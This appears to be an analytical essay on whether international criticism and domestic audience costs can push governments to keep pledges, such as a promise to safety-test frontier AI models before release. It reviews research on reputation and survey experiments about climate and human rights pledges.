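# How international criticism imposes costs on governments, and whether it could do so over frontier AI

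## What it takes for criticism to cost a government something

International criticism is public disapproval of a government's conduct by foreign states, international bodies or foreign groups. Governments make many promises to one another that no court can enforce and that carry no agreed penalty. A government that breaks such a promise may have only criticism to fear. Scholars use the term "naming and shaming" when critics publicly identify a government as having broken a rule or promise in order to make it change. Much of the research on this practice concerns human rights, though lawyers and political scientists have asked similar questions about trade deals, debts, alliances and environmental treaties.

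Criticism by itself takes nothing away from a government. Kinzelbach and Lehmann's *Can Shaming Promote Human Rights?* describes shaming as an attempt to raise the costs of misconduct, and points out that it needs an audience to work. An audience is a group that hears the criticism and could make the government lose something for what it did. A channel is the chain of steps from the criticism, through one audience, to a loss for the government. Diplomats disagree about whether publicity helps. The Azerbaijani journalist Khadija Ismayilova, expecting arrest in 2014, left a letter asking foreign diplomats to protest as loudly as they could. Catherine Ashton, then the EU's foreign policy chief, had told the European Parliament that quiet talks could often achieve more. Quiet talks may well work, but they have no audience, so they would work in some other way.

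Critics want compliance, meaning conduct that matches what a state has promised or what a rule requires, whatever the motive. Rousseau (2018), in *Power, Mechanisms, and Denunciations*, distinguishes compliance from commitment, which is agreeing to a rule in the first place, and warns against treating compliance as all or nothing. A government under pressure from several sides may keep only part of a promise for years.

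### What governments have promised about frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable current AI systems. Lawmakers who need a more precise definition often use the amount of computation that goes into training a model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that EU law sets its threshold at 10^25 arithmetic operations, while a Biden administration executive order required reports from developers above 10^26. Companies build these systems, and states permit, test, buy or restrict them. Foreign critics would therefore usually be complaining about something a government allowed or failed to prevent, so its ministers can blame somebody else more easily than they could over a tariff or a prison.

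By late 2026 governments had endorsed many texts on AI. Scholefield and colleagues list the principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies (2019), UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics (2021), the G7's Hiroshima Process (2023) and the Council of Europe's framework convention (2024). They note that many such initiatives consist of voluntary commitments or broad principles. More followed in the summer of 2026, which Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) describe in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. All 193 UN member states had seats at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement to create a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. The United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of a pro-growth approach. G7 leaders made commitments on child safety but left the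 Hiroshima Process out of their texts, although its reporting framework had been updated only weeks before.

The nearest thing to a government promise to test frontier models is a set of voluntary arrangements in the United States. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers can voluntarily give the federal government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. The order expressly does not create mandatory licensing. The government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. None of these texts obliges a state to have every frontier model tested before release.

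A stronger promise might take the form of pledge and review, in which each state sets its own promise and others examine its record. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change, each country chooses its own emissions target, reports on its progress and submits to review, but nobody fines a country that falls short. States will join such a scheme even when they would refuse a binding limit. The drawback is that the scheme depends on a bad review being damaging in itself.

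Suppose a government has pledged that a public institute will test every frontier model before release. The country's leading developer is racing a foreign rival and asks to skip the test. The government agrees, and the developer releases the model. Foreign governments and safety groups protest. What, if anything, does the government lose?

### The links in a channel

Somebody has to observe the conduct. In the hypothetical case, this is fairly easy if the institute publishes its results, because anyone who looks can see that a report is missing. A superficial test would be much harder to spot. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe, so an outsider cannot simply compare the test's verdict with the truth. The criticism must then reach an audience despite censorship and competing news.

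The audience must also disapprove, and accused governments work hard to prevent that. Morse and Pratt (2019) observe that nearly all states offer some justification when they violate international rules, which they interpret as an attempt to limit reputational damage. They were struck that Sweden, with its strong human rights record, had offered a legally dubious defence, while Kyrgyzstan, known for corruption, had appealed to its principled respect for its commitments. A government can go further and offer a counter-narrative, an account of the criticism meant to discredit it or turn it to the government's advantage. Kinzelbach and Lehmann give the example of accusing critics of neocolonial interference. In the AI case, the obvious counter-narrative is that critics want to slow the country down so that their own firms can catch up.

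Disapproval harms a government only if the audience holds something the government values (votes, loans, market access, skilled labour, a place in negotiations) and is willing to withhold it. Audiences have a poor record of doing so. Brewster (2009), in *The limits of reputation on compliance*, notes that governments with the worst human rights records are still invited to join new human rights treaties.

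Finally, the government has to foresee the loss before it acts. A loss that ministers didn't expect may influence their later decisions, but it didn't deter them from this one. Deterrence depends on the loss they expect, which can be larger or smaller than the actual loss.

### A simple model

The following model is only an illustration, and nobody has measured its terms. For each audience, take the chance that the criticism reaches it, the chance that it acts once reached, and the size of the loss if it does. Multiply the three, then add up the results across audiences:

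expected cost = sum over audiences of (chance of being reached × chance of acting × size of the loss)

Criticism deters the government if this sum exceeds what the government gains by breaking the promise. The chance of an audience being reached depends on whether the breach is discovered and the news spreads, and the chance of its acting depends on whether it disapproves and is willing to do something about it. If each of these four steps has a 70 per cent chance once the step before it has happened, the audience acts only 24 per cent of the time.

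Now put invented numbers on the skipped test. Let the government's gain from an early launch be worth 10 units.

| Audience | Chance of being reached | Chance of acting | Size of the loss | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | 0.4 | 0.05 | 100 | 2.0 |
| Other states | 0.9 | 0.2 | 30 | 5.4 |
| Investors | 0.8 | 0.1 | 20 | 1.6 |
| AI researchers | 0.9 | 0.1 | 20 | 1.8 |

The total is 10.8, so the government runs the test. Voters control the government's tenure, by far the most valuable thing at stake, but they add little to the total because few would change their vote over a missing test report. If the government can keep the news from voters altogether, their row falls to zero regardless of its other figures, the total drops to 8.8, and the government skips the test.

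A row can also be negative. Suppose foreign protest annoys voters, so that those who hear of it have a 0.3 chance of rallying to the government, and the rally is worth 20 units to it. The row becomes 0.4 × 0.3 × −20, or −2.4, and the total falls to 6.4. The government still expects to lose something from the breach, but less than the 8.8 it would expect to lose if voters heard nothing.

Adding the rows assumes that each audience acts independently, which is often false. For example, investors may act only after other states threaten restrictions. Kinzelbach and Lehmann report from the human rights literature that shaming works best when domestic and foreign critics coordinate, so two channels together can have a greater effect than the sum of their separate effects. The combined effect can also be smaller than that sum. Rousseau describes research in which material rewards crowded out other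 reasons for respecting a norm.

Some scholars would reject this approach, arguing that governments often follow rules because they have come to think them right. The model leaves out that motive. Brewster's objection to reputational theories of law can also be made against the model. When the Bush administration raised steel tariffs in 2002, in breach of world trade rules, one could argue just as easily that the damage to the American reputation was very large as that it was very small. A theory that relies on costs nobody can estimate in advance fits every outcome. The model's more modest use is to show, for any claim that criticism will hurt a government, which figure the claim depends on.

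### Reputation, status, legitimacy and punishment

When people say a state is "losing face" or "losing standing", they can mean at least four different losses. Reputation is what others believe about how a state will behave, based on its past behavior. Status is its rank in the eyes of other states. A country can be reliable without ranking high, or powerful and admired but unreliable. Legitimacy is the belief that a government, or something it does, is rightful. Material punishment is the withdrawal of money, trade, arms or technology.

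An action can be legitimate without complying with international law. Brewster cites the independent commission that called NATO's bombing of Serbia over Kosovo illegal but legitimate. She similarly distinguishes a reputation for compliance from a reputation as a "good global citizen". A state that refuses to join a climate treaty breaks no promise, but many people will still think badly of it.

After a breach, other states may trust a government less or try to punish it, and the two responses are easy to confuse. *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* (Downs and Jones, 2002) distinguishes them by where states cut cooperation. States that have lost trust in a partner protect themselves by cutting cooperation where the partner's next breach would hurt them most, while states that want to punish cut it where that will hurt the partner most. The United States threatened to oppose China's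 entry to the World Trade Organization over human rights because this was the leverage it had, not because it had concluded that China would cheat on tariffs. Similarly, a government that responds to the skipped AI test by refusing to deploy the untested model is acting on lost trust, while one that responds with tariffs on steel is punishing.

### What a broken promise does to a reputation

Reputation has the most developed theory of the four. In *Reputation and International Law*, Guzman (2006) assumes that states care only about their own interests, and argues that such a state would still value a good reputation because others believe its promises and will make larger concessions in exchange for them. In a later book, according to Thompson's summary, he discussed reputation alongside reciprocity (the fear that other states will stop cooperating in turn) and retaliation (the fear that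 they will punish).

On this account, a breach damages a state's reputation only if others expected it to comply. Guzman assumes that observers know how much of a burden keeping a promise places on a state. They expect a state with a good reputation to comply if the burden is below some level, say 8, and a state with a bad reputation to comply only if it is below a lower level, say 3. If the burden of running a promised AI test is 2, observers expect either kind of state to run it, and they learn nothing when the government does. If the burden is 12, they expect neither kind to run it. Between 3 and 8, they expect only a state with a good reputation to run the test, so the government's choice moves its reputation up or down. In Guzman's own examples, Iceland would earn no credit for keeping a pact not to invade Lesotho, and a country in civil war loses no reputation when it fails to enforce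 an environmental treaty in places too dangerous for its officials.

An AI pledge that only requires what developers already do builds no trust. If other governments expect a country in a technological race to exempt its leading developer from a pledge, doing so won't damage its reputation.

Four years earlier, Downs and Jones had doubted that a state has a single reputation to lose. How hard it is to keep an agreement changes over time, for reasons that differ by field: a recession may strain a trade pact without affecting a pesticide agreement. After a breach, they argue, other states should lower their trust only in agreements that the same kind of shock affects and that the offender values no more than the one it broke. The United States was behind on its UN dues but paid its NATO bills, and officials at each organization planned accordingly. The NATO allies fought Milosevic's Yugoslavia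 together while in a trade dispute with one another over bananas. A government that skips the AI test under commercial pressure has thus given others reason to doubt its promises where the same pressure applies, such as on reporting AI accidents, but little reason to doubt its alliances.

Guzman replies that separate reputations concentrate the effect instead of removing it. If only trade conduct counts towards a trade reputation, each breach of a trade deal matters more, and a state that wants future trade deals will be careful. This is a fair reply, but it applies only when the state wants future deals in the same field. So far, few governments badly want an AI agreement that they might fail to get. In *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion*, Blandford objects that exclusion from treaties is too narrow a measure of the loss, since a violation can also lead other states to see the violator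 as a security threat. Being seen as a threat may matter more for AI than for most subjects.

Survey experiments, in which researchers randomly give respondents different texts and compare their answers, offer some evidence on how far distrust spreads. In *Reputation and Compliance with International Human Rights Law* (2019), Kim told some Americans that South Korea had kept a treaty on prisoners of war and others that it had broken it. Confidence that South Korea would keep a new treaty on protecting artefacts in wartime was 23 percentage points lower among those told of the breach. The same group's confidence was 10 points higher for a tariff treaty than for the artefacts treaty, which fits Downs and Jones. Perhaps Americans expect every country to keep tariff deals, though many respondents wrote that they saw the issues as separate. South Koreans asked to guess Americans' views expected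 no such gap. They overestimated how far the damage would spread, and because deterrence depends on the losses a government expects, that error favours compliance.

The loss of trust also depends on whether the observer is a rival or an ally. Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, asked 1,515 American adults about a future military build-up by China or Japan, and told half of them that it departed from an earlier commitment to peace or restraint. The reminder cut the share who would believe future promises by 18 points for China, a rival, and by 5 points for Japan, an ally, though the drop for Japan was not statistically significant. Respondents still wanted to cooperate on shared concerns with states they no longer believed. If the pattern holds for AI, the state that skipped the test would lose the most trust among rivals, who trusted it little to begin with,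 while its allies would tend to excuse it.

This reasoning assumes that the reputation at stake belongs to the state, but a particular government decides whether to break the promise. Brewster asks which of them holds the reputation, and either way the government has less to lose. If it belongs to the state, a government two years from an election will bear only a small part of a loss that stretches over decades. If it belongs to the government, the loss is smaller and the next government can start afresh. Her example is the American detention camp at Guantánamo Bay. If foreign observers blamed the Bush administration, a new president could repair the damage fairly quickly. If they blamed the voters who would support such policies, repair would take longer. If they blamed a constitution that gives presidents a free hand in wartime, no single election could repair it. In *The Domestic Sources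 of International Reputation*, Goldfien, Joseph and McManus tie reputation even more closely to individuals, arguing that a leader's choices at home may shape it as much as past foreign policy does.

Brewster also objects that when an agreement protects something all countries share, such as the climate, shutting out an unreliable member defeats the purpose, because the agreement needs that member's participation. The same would hold for a pact on testing frontier models. Excluding the few states with leading developers would harm the pact most, and those states have the most to gain from skipping a test.

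## Voters and broken international promises

Other states may hesitate to shut out a government whose participation they need, but voters can replace the government and leave the agreement in place. If voters dislike broken promises, a pledge made abroad restrains ministers at home as soon as they make it, before anyone abroad complains. Political scientists use the term "audience cost" for the approval or support that a leader loses at home for breaking a public commitment.

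### Fearon's argument

The idea comes from the study of war. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modelled a crisis in which two leaders each choose, at every moment, whether to attack, back down or escalate. Neither leader knows how willing the other is to fight, and both have reason to exaggerate their own willingness, so ordinary threats carry little information. Fearon assumes that the confrontation is public, that citizens punish a leader who backs down, and that the punishment grows as the confrontation goes on.

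Suppose that war would do 3 units of harm to a determined leader and 12 to a reluctant one (invented numbers). Once backing down would do 5 units of harm to either, only the determined leader would rather fight. A reluctant leader who foresees having to back down has good reason to do it early, when it does less harm. An adversary who sees a leader still escalating can therefore infer that the leader is probably willing to fight. Fearon concluded that the side with the stronger domestic audience, such as a democracy, is less likely to back down.

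The reasoning about threats also applies to promises. A government will keep a pledge if the audience cost of breaking it exceeds the gain, but voters impose that cost only if they object to the broken promise itself, whatever they think of the policy.

If the pledge is meant to reassure foreigners, they too must believe that voters would punish a breach. In *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, Takei, Moon and Imada (2026) found that their 1,404 American respondents expected a foreign leader who backed down from a threat against the United States to be punished at home. Respondents expected much the same in a dictatorship as in a democracy, which fits poorly with Fearon's view that democracies have the advantage.

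### Groups that use a promise against their own government

Beth Simmons, in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), gave citizens a more active part than Fearon, whose audience only reacts. She argued that a ratified treaty puts its subject on the national agenda, gives lawyers something to argue in court, and encourages people to campaign. In her account, people join a campaign when the gain from winning, multiplied by the chance of winning, outweighs the effort and danger. A treaty can raise both that chance and the gain people see. Simmons expected the largest effects in countries that are neither stable democracies nor stable dictatorships, because people there still have rights to win and some prospect of winning them.

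It is hard to say how much each of these routes contributes. *Condemning or Condoning the Perpetrators*, which reviews this work, describes the evidence on their separate effects as sparse. A voluntary AI pledge would lack the route through the courts, but a safety group could still quote it to ministers and journalists, which is easier than persuading them from scratch that testing matters.

In *Why Comply?* (2005), Xinyuan Dai argues that some groups gain when a government complies with an international agreement and others lose, and that the government weighs each group's interests by its electoral leverage and its ability to observe what the government has done. A large group that can't observe the government's conduct may therefore have less influence than a small one that can. Suppose the public has 40 per cent of the electoral leverage on an issue but notices only one breach in ten,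 while an industry has 5 per cent and notices every breach. If influence is simply leverage multiplied by the share of breaches noticed, the public scores 4 and the industry 5.

Almost everyone has some interest in AI testing, but almost no one has a reason to read a test report, while the developer knows exactly which tests the government has waived. If an international body published a list of tested models, the public would notice a larger share of breaches, even if the body punished no one. *Audience, agenda setting, and issue salience in international negotiations* makes the compatible argument that the audience shrinks to interest groups and the attentive public when an issue matters little to voters.

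### Do voters mind the broken promise or the policy?

Michael Tomz ran the best-known test of Fearon's assumption in 2007. Some Americans read about a president who stayed out of a foreign conflict, and others about a president who threatened to intervene and then stayed out. Readers gave lower ratings to the president who had made the empty threat, although both presidents kept American troops at home.

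This result may reflect more than punishment for inconsistency, because one of the two presidents also threatened a war, and some respondents may object to that whatever happens next. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, call this a belligerence cost and distinguish it from the inconsistency cost that Fearon's theory needs. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 60 per cent approve of a president who keeps quiet and stays out, 52 per cent approve of one who has just issued a threat, and 45 per cent approve once that president has backed down. The standard comparison gives an audience cost of 15 points, but 8 come from making the threat and only 7 from breaking it. Kertzer and Brutger concluded from their own experiment that earlier ones may have overestimated how much people care about inconsistency, and that the balance between the two costs depends on which voters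 a leader relies on. *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019) also questions whether the earlier survey texts had isolated a concern for the nation's reputation.

A pledge to test AI models threatens nobody, so voters would have no belligerence to punish. It is closer to a promise to stay out of a war. In *Backing Out or Backing In?*, Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015) reasoned that voters who value consistency should also punish a president who makes such a promise and then joins the war. In their experiment voters did, but considerably less than they punished an empty threat. Quek found a similar penalty in 2017. Takei and Paolino repeated the 2015 experiment in 2023 and found no penalty for joining, which Takei takes to mean that the effect may depend on time and context. The evidence is weakest for promises of restraint, the kind most AI agreements would contain.

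Voters' opinions of the policy itself can also affect how they react to a broken promise. *International Law and Public Attitudes Toward Torture* (Wallace 2013) found that Americans were less willing to support torture when they learned of legal commitments against it, even though people feel strongly about the subject. On trade, however, *Promises or Policies?* (Chaudoin 2014) found that people who already favoured or opposed restrictions reacted little on learning that their leader had broken an agreement. Only those without an opinion on trade policy minded much.

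Voters may sincerely disapprove when a government breaks an AI pledge, but their disapproval may do ministers almost no political harm. Testing models before release is a technical subject on which many people may have no settled view, so a broken promise could sway more of them than a broken trade deal would. However, people with no view on a subject are also unlikely to follow news about it or let it decide their vote.

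### Voluntary pledges on climate

The Paris Agreement is the closest comparison to a voluntary AI pledge. Tingley and Tomz (2020) ran three experiments on American adults for *International commitments and domestic opinion*. In the main one, 2,230 people imagined a future in which the United States had either joined the agreement and pledged to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 25 per cent within ten years, or had refused to join. They were then shown policies in pairs and chose one from each pair. A 25 per cent cut would cost the average household $32 a month, a 10 per cent cut would cost $10, and doing nothing would be free.

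The pledge raised support for the 25 per cent cut over doing nothing from 64 to 78 per cent, and over the cheaper cut from 36 to 65 per cent. Republicans moved at least as much as Democrats, with 46 per cent choosing the larger cut over inaction without a pledge and 66 per cent with one. Another 1,574 people saw other prices, and the pledge added 14 or 15 points to support for action over inaction, even at $128 a month. But when the alternative was the cheaper cut, the pledge turned a minority into a majority only at $32 and $64. At $128, most people refused the larger cut even with the pledge.

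Another 1,248 people read about pledges of a different size. The table shows the percentage who preferred each policy, with the main experiment's results for comparison.

| Government's pledge | 25% cut over no action | 25% cut over 10% cut | 10% cut over no action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 36 | 74 |
| 10% | 76 | 28 | 84 |
| 25% | 78 | 65 | 75 |
| 30% | 69 | 57 | 71 |

People seem to judge policies against the pledge. A 10 per cent pledge made the 10 per cent cut look sufficient and reduced support for going further. Every policy on offer broke the 30 per cent pledge, so that pledge gave the better policy less of an advantage. If AI testing works similarly, a government that promises to test every model when its institute can test only half may get little credit for testing half. A government that promises to test only the largest models may weaken support for testing the rest.

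Telling some respondents that the Paris Agreement carries no penalties made no difference. That matters for AI, where penalties are unlikely. But respondents in the pledge condition had unusually good information, because the survey labelled each policy as honouring or violating the promise. Respondents were also choosing policies, and a voter can prefer the policy that keeps a promise without turning against a leader who breaks it. Tingley and Tomz separately tested the effect of criticism from foreign governments in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*.

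In *Do Pledges Bind?*, Casler, Clark and Zucker (2024) tested whether rejecting a national climate pledge loses a candidate votes. They showed 2,013 American adults pairs of imaginary presidential candidates who differed in party, age, tax plans and other traits, including whether they would meet the pledge. Rejecting it lowered a candidate's expected vote share by 6 points. Only a promise to cut taxes solely for high earners lowered it more, by 16 points. The effect of rejecting the pledge differed sharply by party, with support falling by 13 points among Democrats but rising slightly among Republicans. When the candidates came from different parties, most voters chose their own party's candidate. Democrats chose the Democrat 67 per cent of the time overall, and 60 per cent of the time when that candidate rejected the pledge.

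A six-point loss would decide many elections, but every respondent in the experiment knew where the candidates stood. If only four voters in ten heard about a breach and the others didn't react, the loss would fall to 2.4 points. Candidates who rejected the pledge also said they were doing so to keep energy cheap. In a different experiment by Casler and colleagues that included no such excuse, even Republicans disapproved of a president whose policies broke the pledge. A government that skipped an AI test would offer an excuse, most likely that delay would give a foreign rival the lead.

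That other experiment, with 1,232 participants, also produced the largest effect in this literature. On a scale from 0 to 1, approval was about 0.45 lower for a president whose policies put the pledge out of reach than for one whose policies would meet it. The president in the story had taken office after the pledge was made, so participants penalized breaking even an inherited promise. Approval of the pledge-breaker was slightly lower when China and Europe were keeping their own promises (0.25) than when they were not (0.31). Governments in an AI race might therefore lose less approval if each could point to the other's breach, but this difference is small compared with the penalty for the breach itself.

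Most of the 0.45 could still reflect dislike of weak climate policy. Casler and colleagues therefore ran another experiment on about 2,000 people, in which every respondent read about a president who supported electric cars and renewable energy. Some also read that independent monitors thought these policies made the country much more likely to meet its goal. Approval rose by 0.037, from 0.546 to 0.583. Of these climate experiments, this one comes closest to isolating the effect of the promise, and the effect is tiny. It may even be overstated, because the extra sentence also tells people that the policies work. But the experiment compares hearing that the country is likely to meet its goal with hearing nothing about it, and people might react more strongly to an openly broken promise than to a kept one. Subtracting one figure from the other wouldn't give the true effect of inconsistency,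 but the two give little reason to think it is anywhere near 0.45.

### Promises about powerful AI

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) apply audience costs to a much larger promise. They imagine that the United States is about to build AI that outperforms people at most or all cognitive tasks, and that its adversaries fear it will use this AI to threaten their survival. The adversaries might attack first, so Washington could try to reassure them by publicly vowing never to use AI that way. Patell and Guest call such a vow "tying hands", a term from Fearon's later work for any step that adds a penalty only if the government breaks its word.

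They doubt that it would be enough. To reassure an adversary, the penalty for breaking the vow must outweigh what even an aggressive American government would expect to gain. Otherwise such a government could make the vow and break it once it had the technology. If breaking it could bring lasting dominance over every rival, ordinary audience costs seem small by comparison. An adversary also has to worry about who will be in office by then, and whether people close to gaining such power will still want what they wanted before.

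Patell and Guest add that it is unclear whether American voters would want to punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the breach seemed to benefit the United States. The mixed results on promises to stay out of wars support their caution. They cite Takei's experiment on China and Japan as evidence that audience costs can make assurances credible, but Takei asked Americans to judge foreign governments, so the experiment measures reputation abroad and doesn't show whether voters would punish their own leaders. Unlike many studies of voters, it kept each country's build-up the same with or without the broken commitment, so dislike of the policy can't explain the loss of trust. Results were less consistent on Takei's other measures, which covered support for the policy, willingness to work with the government, and trust in the government and its citizens.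 Only three of the eight comparisons on these measures showed a statistically significant loss.

Patell and Guest think a country that used AI to dominate others would lose the goodwill it could have earned by sharing the benefits. They think this loss is too small to make a vow credible by itself, and that it would probably work better for the government to put assets in escrow and forfeit them if it broke its word. Adversaries would then not have to guess what American voters will do, but the assets would have to be worth more than what the government could gain by breaking the vow.

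Their argument is weaker for the skipped test. A few weeks' head start for one developer is worth far less than dominance, so a modest audience cost might be enough to keep the test from being skipped. The promise would also protect the government's own citizens, who would have a reason to object even if they cared nothing for promises to foreigners. But much of their anger would be about the missing test, and a government that had never made the promise would face that anger too.

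## Foreign criticism and domestic opinion

In most of the experiments on broken promises, respondents learned what their own government had done but heard nothing from abroad. Foreign criticism can impose costs through voters only if it changes the opinion they would have formed anyway. It could do so in either direction, and human rights scholars have argued for years about which is more common. Tingley and Tomz studied the question for the Paris Agreement in a 2022 article, which is still the closest study of how criticism affects a voluntary pledge.

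### How criticism could move citizens, or fail to

Citizens may learn from a foreign minister's complaint that their own government excused a developer from a promised safety test. Foreign criticism can also persuade people who already knew, but saw the decision as ordinary policy, that it was wrong. Or it can alert them to damage abroad, such as a reputation for unreliability. Someone with no opinion on AI testing might still dislike making allies warier of the next agreement.

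Criticism backfires when it provokes defiance. Many people draw some of their self-esteem from their country's standing, so they may take criticism of its policy personally and rally to the government or support the policy more strongly. Snyder (2019), in *Backlash against human rights shaming*, argues that anger and resistance are especially likely when cultural outsiders appear to condemn local social practices. A safety test is not really a local custom, so on this argument foreign complaints about a missing one should cause less offence than complaints about religion or family life. A government could still present its leading AI developer as a source of national pride and the complaint as an attack on it.

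Foreign criticism can also fail in a milder way, by leaving the public indifferent. People may distrust the critics' motives, accept the government's rebuttal, or decide that foreign disapproval is easier to bear than fixing the problem. Tingley and Tomz also mention an argument by Carnegie and Carson that publicizing violations can weaken the rule. If foreign governments complain every few months that somebody has skipped an AI test, skipping tests may start to look normal.

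### The Paris experiments

Tingley and Tomz surveyed American adults in September and October 2018, after President Trump had announced that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, and again in January 2021. All respondents read about a future in which the country joined the agreement and pledged to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 25 per cent. The survey randomly varied whether the government then passed no new laws, laws that would cut emissions by 5 per cent, or laws that would cut them by the full 25 per cent. Some respondents also read that many countries had said the United States "should be ashamed of itself". All respondents then said whether they approved of what the government had done overall.

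The main experiment had 2,884 participants. The table shows the percentage who approved.

| What the government did | Without foreign criticism | With foreign criticism | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new laws | 17 | 16 | −1 |
| 5% cut | 64 | 42 | −22 |
| 25% cut | 73 | 70 | −3 |

Criticism greatly changed people's opinion of the government that had kept part of its promise, but had almost no effect on their opinion of the others. Tingley and Tomz had expected this, because people are ambivalent about partial compliance. The government deserves credit for doing something, but it did less than it promised, and critics can draw attention to the shortfall. Foreign criticism of inaction told people nothing new if they already thought it deplorable.

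Approval of inaction was also already so low that criticism could barely reduce it. This can't be the whole explanation, because Tingley and Tomz reached the same conclusions on a five-point scale, where respondents could have moved from mild to strong disapproval. The result for full compliance calls for caution for a different reason: the criticism itself was weaker. Foreign countries couldn't accuse a government that had kept its pledge of breaking it, so they complained only that it was doing too little. That complaint had little effect on Americans, but it was milder than the one that had hurt the government making the 5 per cent cut.

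Respondents had seen the same pledge and the same cut whether or not they read the criticism, and had answered questions on both to show that they had read carefully, so the 22-point fall can't have come from news of the breach. The criticism must have persuaded people that the shortfall mattered, or made them think about negative consequences abroad, but the experiment doesn't separate the two. Outside a survey, criticism might also tell people about a breach they had missed.

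### Calculating the incentive to comply

Tingley and Tomz use "incentive" to mean the approval a government would gain by keeping its whole promise instead of part of it. Without foreign criticism, approval is 73 per cent for full compliance and 64 per cent for partial compliance, a gain of 9 points, which is small for cutting emissions five times as much. If other countries criticise the United States only when it falls short, approval for full compliance is still 73 per cent, but approval for partial compliance is 42 per cent. The gain is then 31 points on these rounded figures (Tingley and Tomz report it as about 30). If other countries criticise the government whatever it does, the figures are 70 and 42 per cent, a gain of 28 points. In both cases the incentive is about three times as large as it is without foreign criticism.

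The incentive to comply fully grew because partial compliance became less popular, while full compliance became no more popular. The same figures imply that criticism also weakens the incentive to take the first step, which critics would like less. A government that moves from doing nothing to the 5 per cent cut gains 47 points without criticism, but only 26 when foreigners criticise both choices. Moving from nothing to the 25 per cent cut gains it 56 points without criticism and 57 when foreigners criticise governments that fall short. Criticism therefore hardly changes the total reward for complying, but moves much of it from the first step to the last.

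A government that finds the large cut too expensive may therefore do less under criticism than it would have done otherwise. Suppose, with invented costs, that each point of approval is worth one unit to the government, the small cut costs 30 units and the large cut costs 45. Without criticism, the small cut has a net value of 34, the large cut 28 and doing nothing 17, so the government makes the small cut. Criticism lowers the net value of the small cut to 12, so the government makes the large one. But if the large cut costs 60, its net value is only 13, and a criticised government does best by doing nothing, which is worth 16. This conclusion follows from Tingley and Tomz's numbers, though they don't draw it themselves and approval is only one of the things a government weighs.

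### Party, and who is criticising

The effect appeared among supporters of both parties but was smaller among Republicans. The table compares the gain from keeping the whole promise when nobody abroad comments with the gain when foreigners criticise the government only if it falls short.

| Respondents | Approval of 5% cut, no criticism | Approval of 5% cut, criticism | Approval of 25% cut, no criticism | Gain without criticism | Gain with criticism |
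|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 80 | 56 | 88 | 8 | 32 |
| Independents | 59 | 35 | 70 | 11 | 35 |
| Republicans | 52 | 37 | 59 | 7 | 22 |

A Republican president who cared only about Republican voters would still have had more reason to comply. But Tingley and Tomz report in the *Appendix to "The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support"* that criticism no longer affected Republicans in the January 2021 survey. They offer no explanation. The scenario has the United States joining the agreement in 2021, so by then respondents could guess that the government was Joe Biden's, which may have changed how Republicans read the scenario.

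The appendix also shows that criticism usually had more effect on people who believed that humans cause climate change and on people who wanted new laws against fossil fuels. Foreign critics seem to have influenced those who already shared their aim but had been willing to accept less.

The 2021 survey, with 2,878 participants, tested whether it matters who criticises. In every version the government made the 5 per cent cut, and the critics were "many countries", allies only, non-allies only, or both. Approval fell by 19 points when the text said "many countries" and by 13 to 16 points in the other versions, but Tingley and Tomz found no systematic difference between the versions. Research on human rights had led them to expect allies to be more persuasive. However, non-allies include neutral countries as well as rivals, and the survey named none of them, so Americans might react differently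 to a rebuke from China.

### Apologising and hitting back

Governments usually respond to criticism. In October 2018 Tingley and Tomz gave another 1,160 people a version in which the American government replied that the other countries were right, apologised and promised to do more. A further 1,214 people read a version in which the government defiantly replied that foreigners had no right to meddle and were trying to hurt or control the United States.

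The apology worked much better. For the 5 per cent cut, criticism lowered opinion of the government by 22 points if it didn't reply, 16 if it was defiant and 8 if it apologised. By the same subtraction as before, keeping the whole promise would gain a defiant government about 25 points and an apologetic one about 17. An apology therefore removes most of the extra pressure that criticism created, without cutting any emissions. Tingley and Tomz doubt that the public would accept apologies indefinitely if no action followed, but they measured opinion only once.

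Defiance looks weak on average because it pleased some voters and annoyed others. According to the appendix, it reduced the damage from 24 points to 9 among independents and from 14 points to 4 among Republicans, and the 4 points were too few to distinguish from zero. Democrats reacted worse to criticism and defiance together than to criticism alone. A government that depends on Republicans and independents could therefore defy foreign critics and lose little support. It could also apologise, which worked better among those two groups than among Democrats. People who dislike foreign pressure evidently don't always punish a government for giving way to it.

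### Why other experiments found less, or the opposite

Koliev, Page and Tallberg (2022), in *The Domestic Impact of International Shaming*, found that criticism over climate policy and human rights both had substantial effects on public opinion in Sweden, among supporters of the governing parties as well as others. As in the United States, criticism had the most effect on people who already favoured the cause. The Swedish government's replies seemed to soften the effect of criticism over climate policy, but they didn't help on human rights, where criticism had also done more harm.

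Israelis reacted quite differently to a lower ranking from the United States. Every year the State Department ranks countries' efforts against human trafficking from Tier 1 (best) to Tier 3 (worst), and in 2021 it moved Israel from Tier 1 to Tier 2. Efrat and Yair (2022), in *International rankings and public opinion*, asked 1,135 Israelis whether their country should invest more in fighting trafficking, even at the expense of fighting other crimes. Some read about the real demotion and some about an imaginary one to Tier 3. A control group read only that the State Department had criticised Israel's efforts.

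In the control group 46 per cent wanted more investment, compared with 45 per cent of those who read of the fall to Tier 2 and 37 per cent of those who read of the fall to Tier 3. The 9-point gap between the control and Tier 3 groups narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance, though an analysis that took account of respondents' age, religion and politics also found lower support in the Tier 3 group. Efrat and Yair had thought defiance unlikely, since the grade came from a friendly country and was worded unemotionally. Moreover, Israeli officials had responded to a real Tier 3 grade in 2001 with raids, investigations and help for victims, but the public evidently didn't share their alarm.

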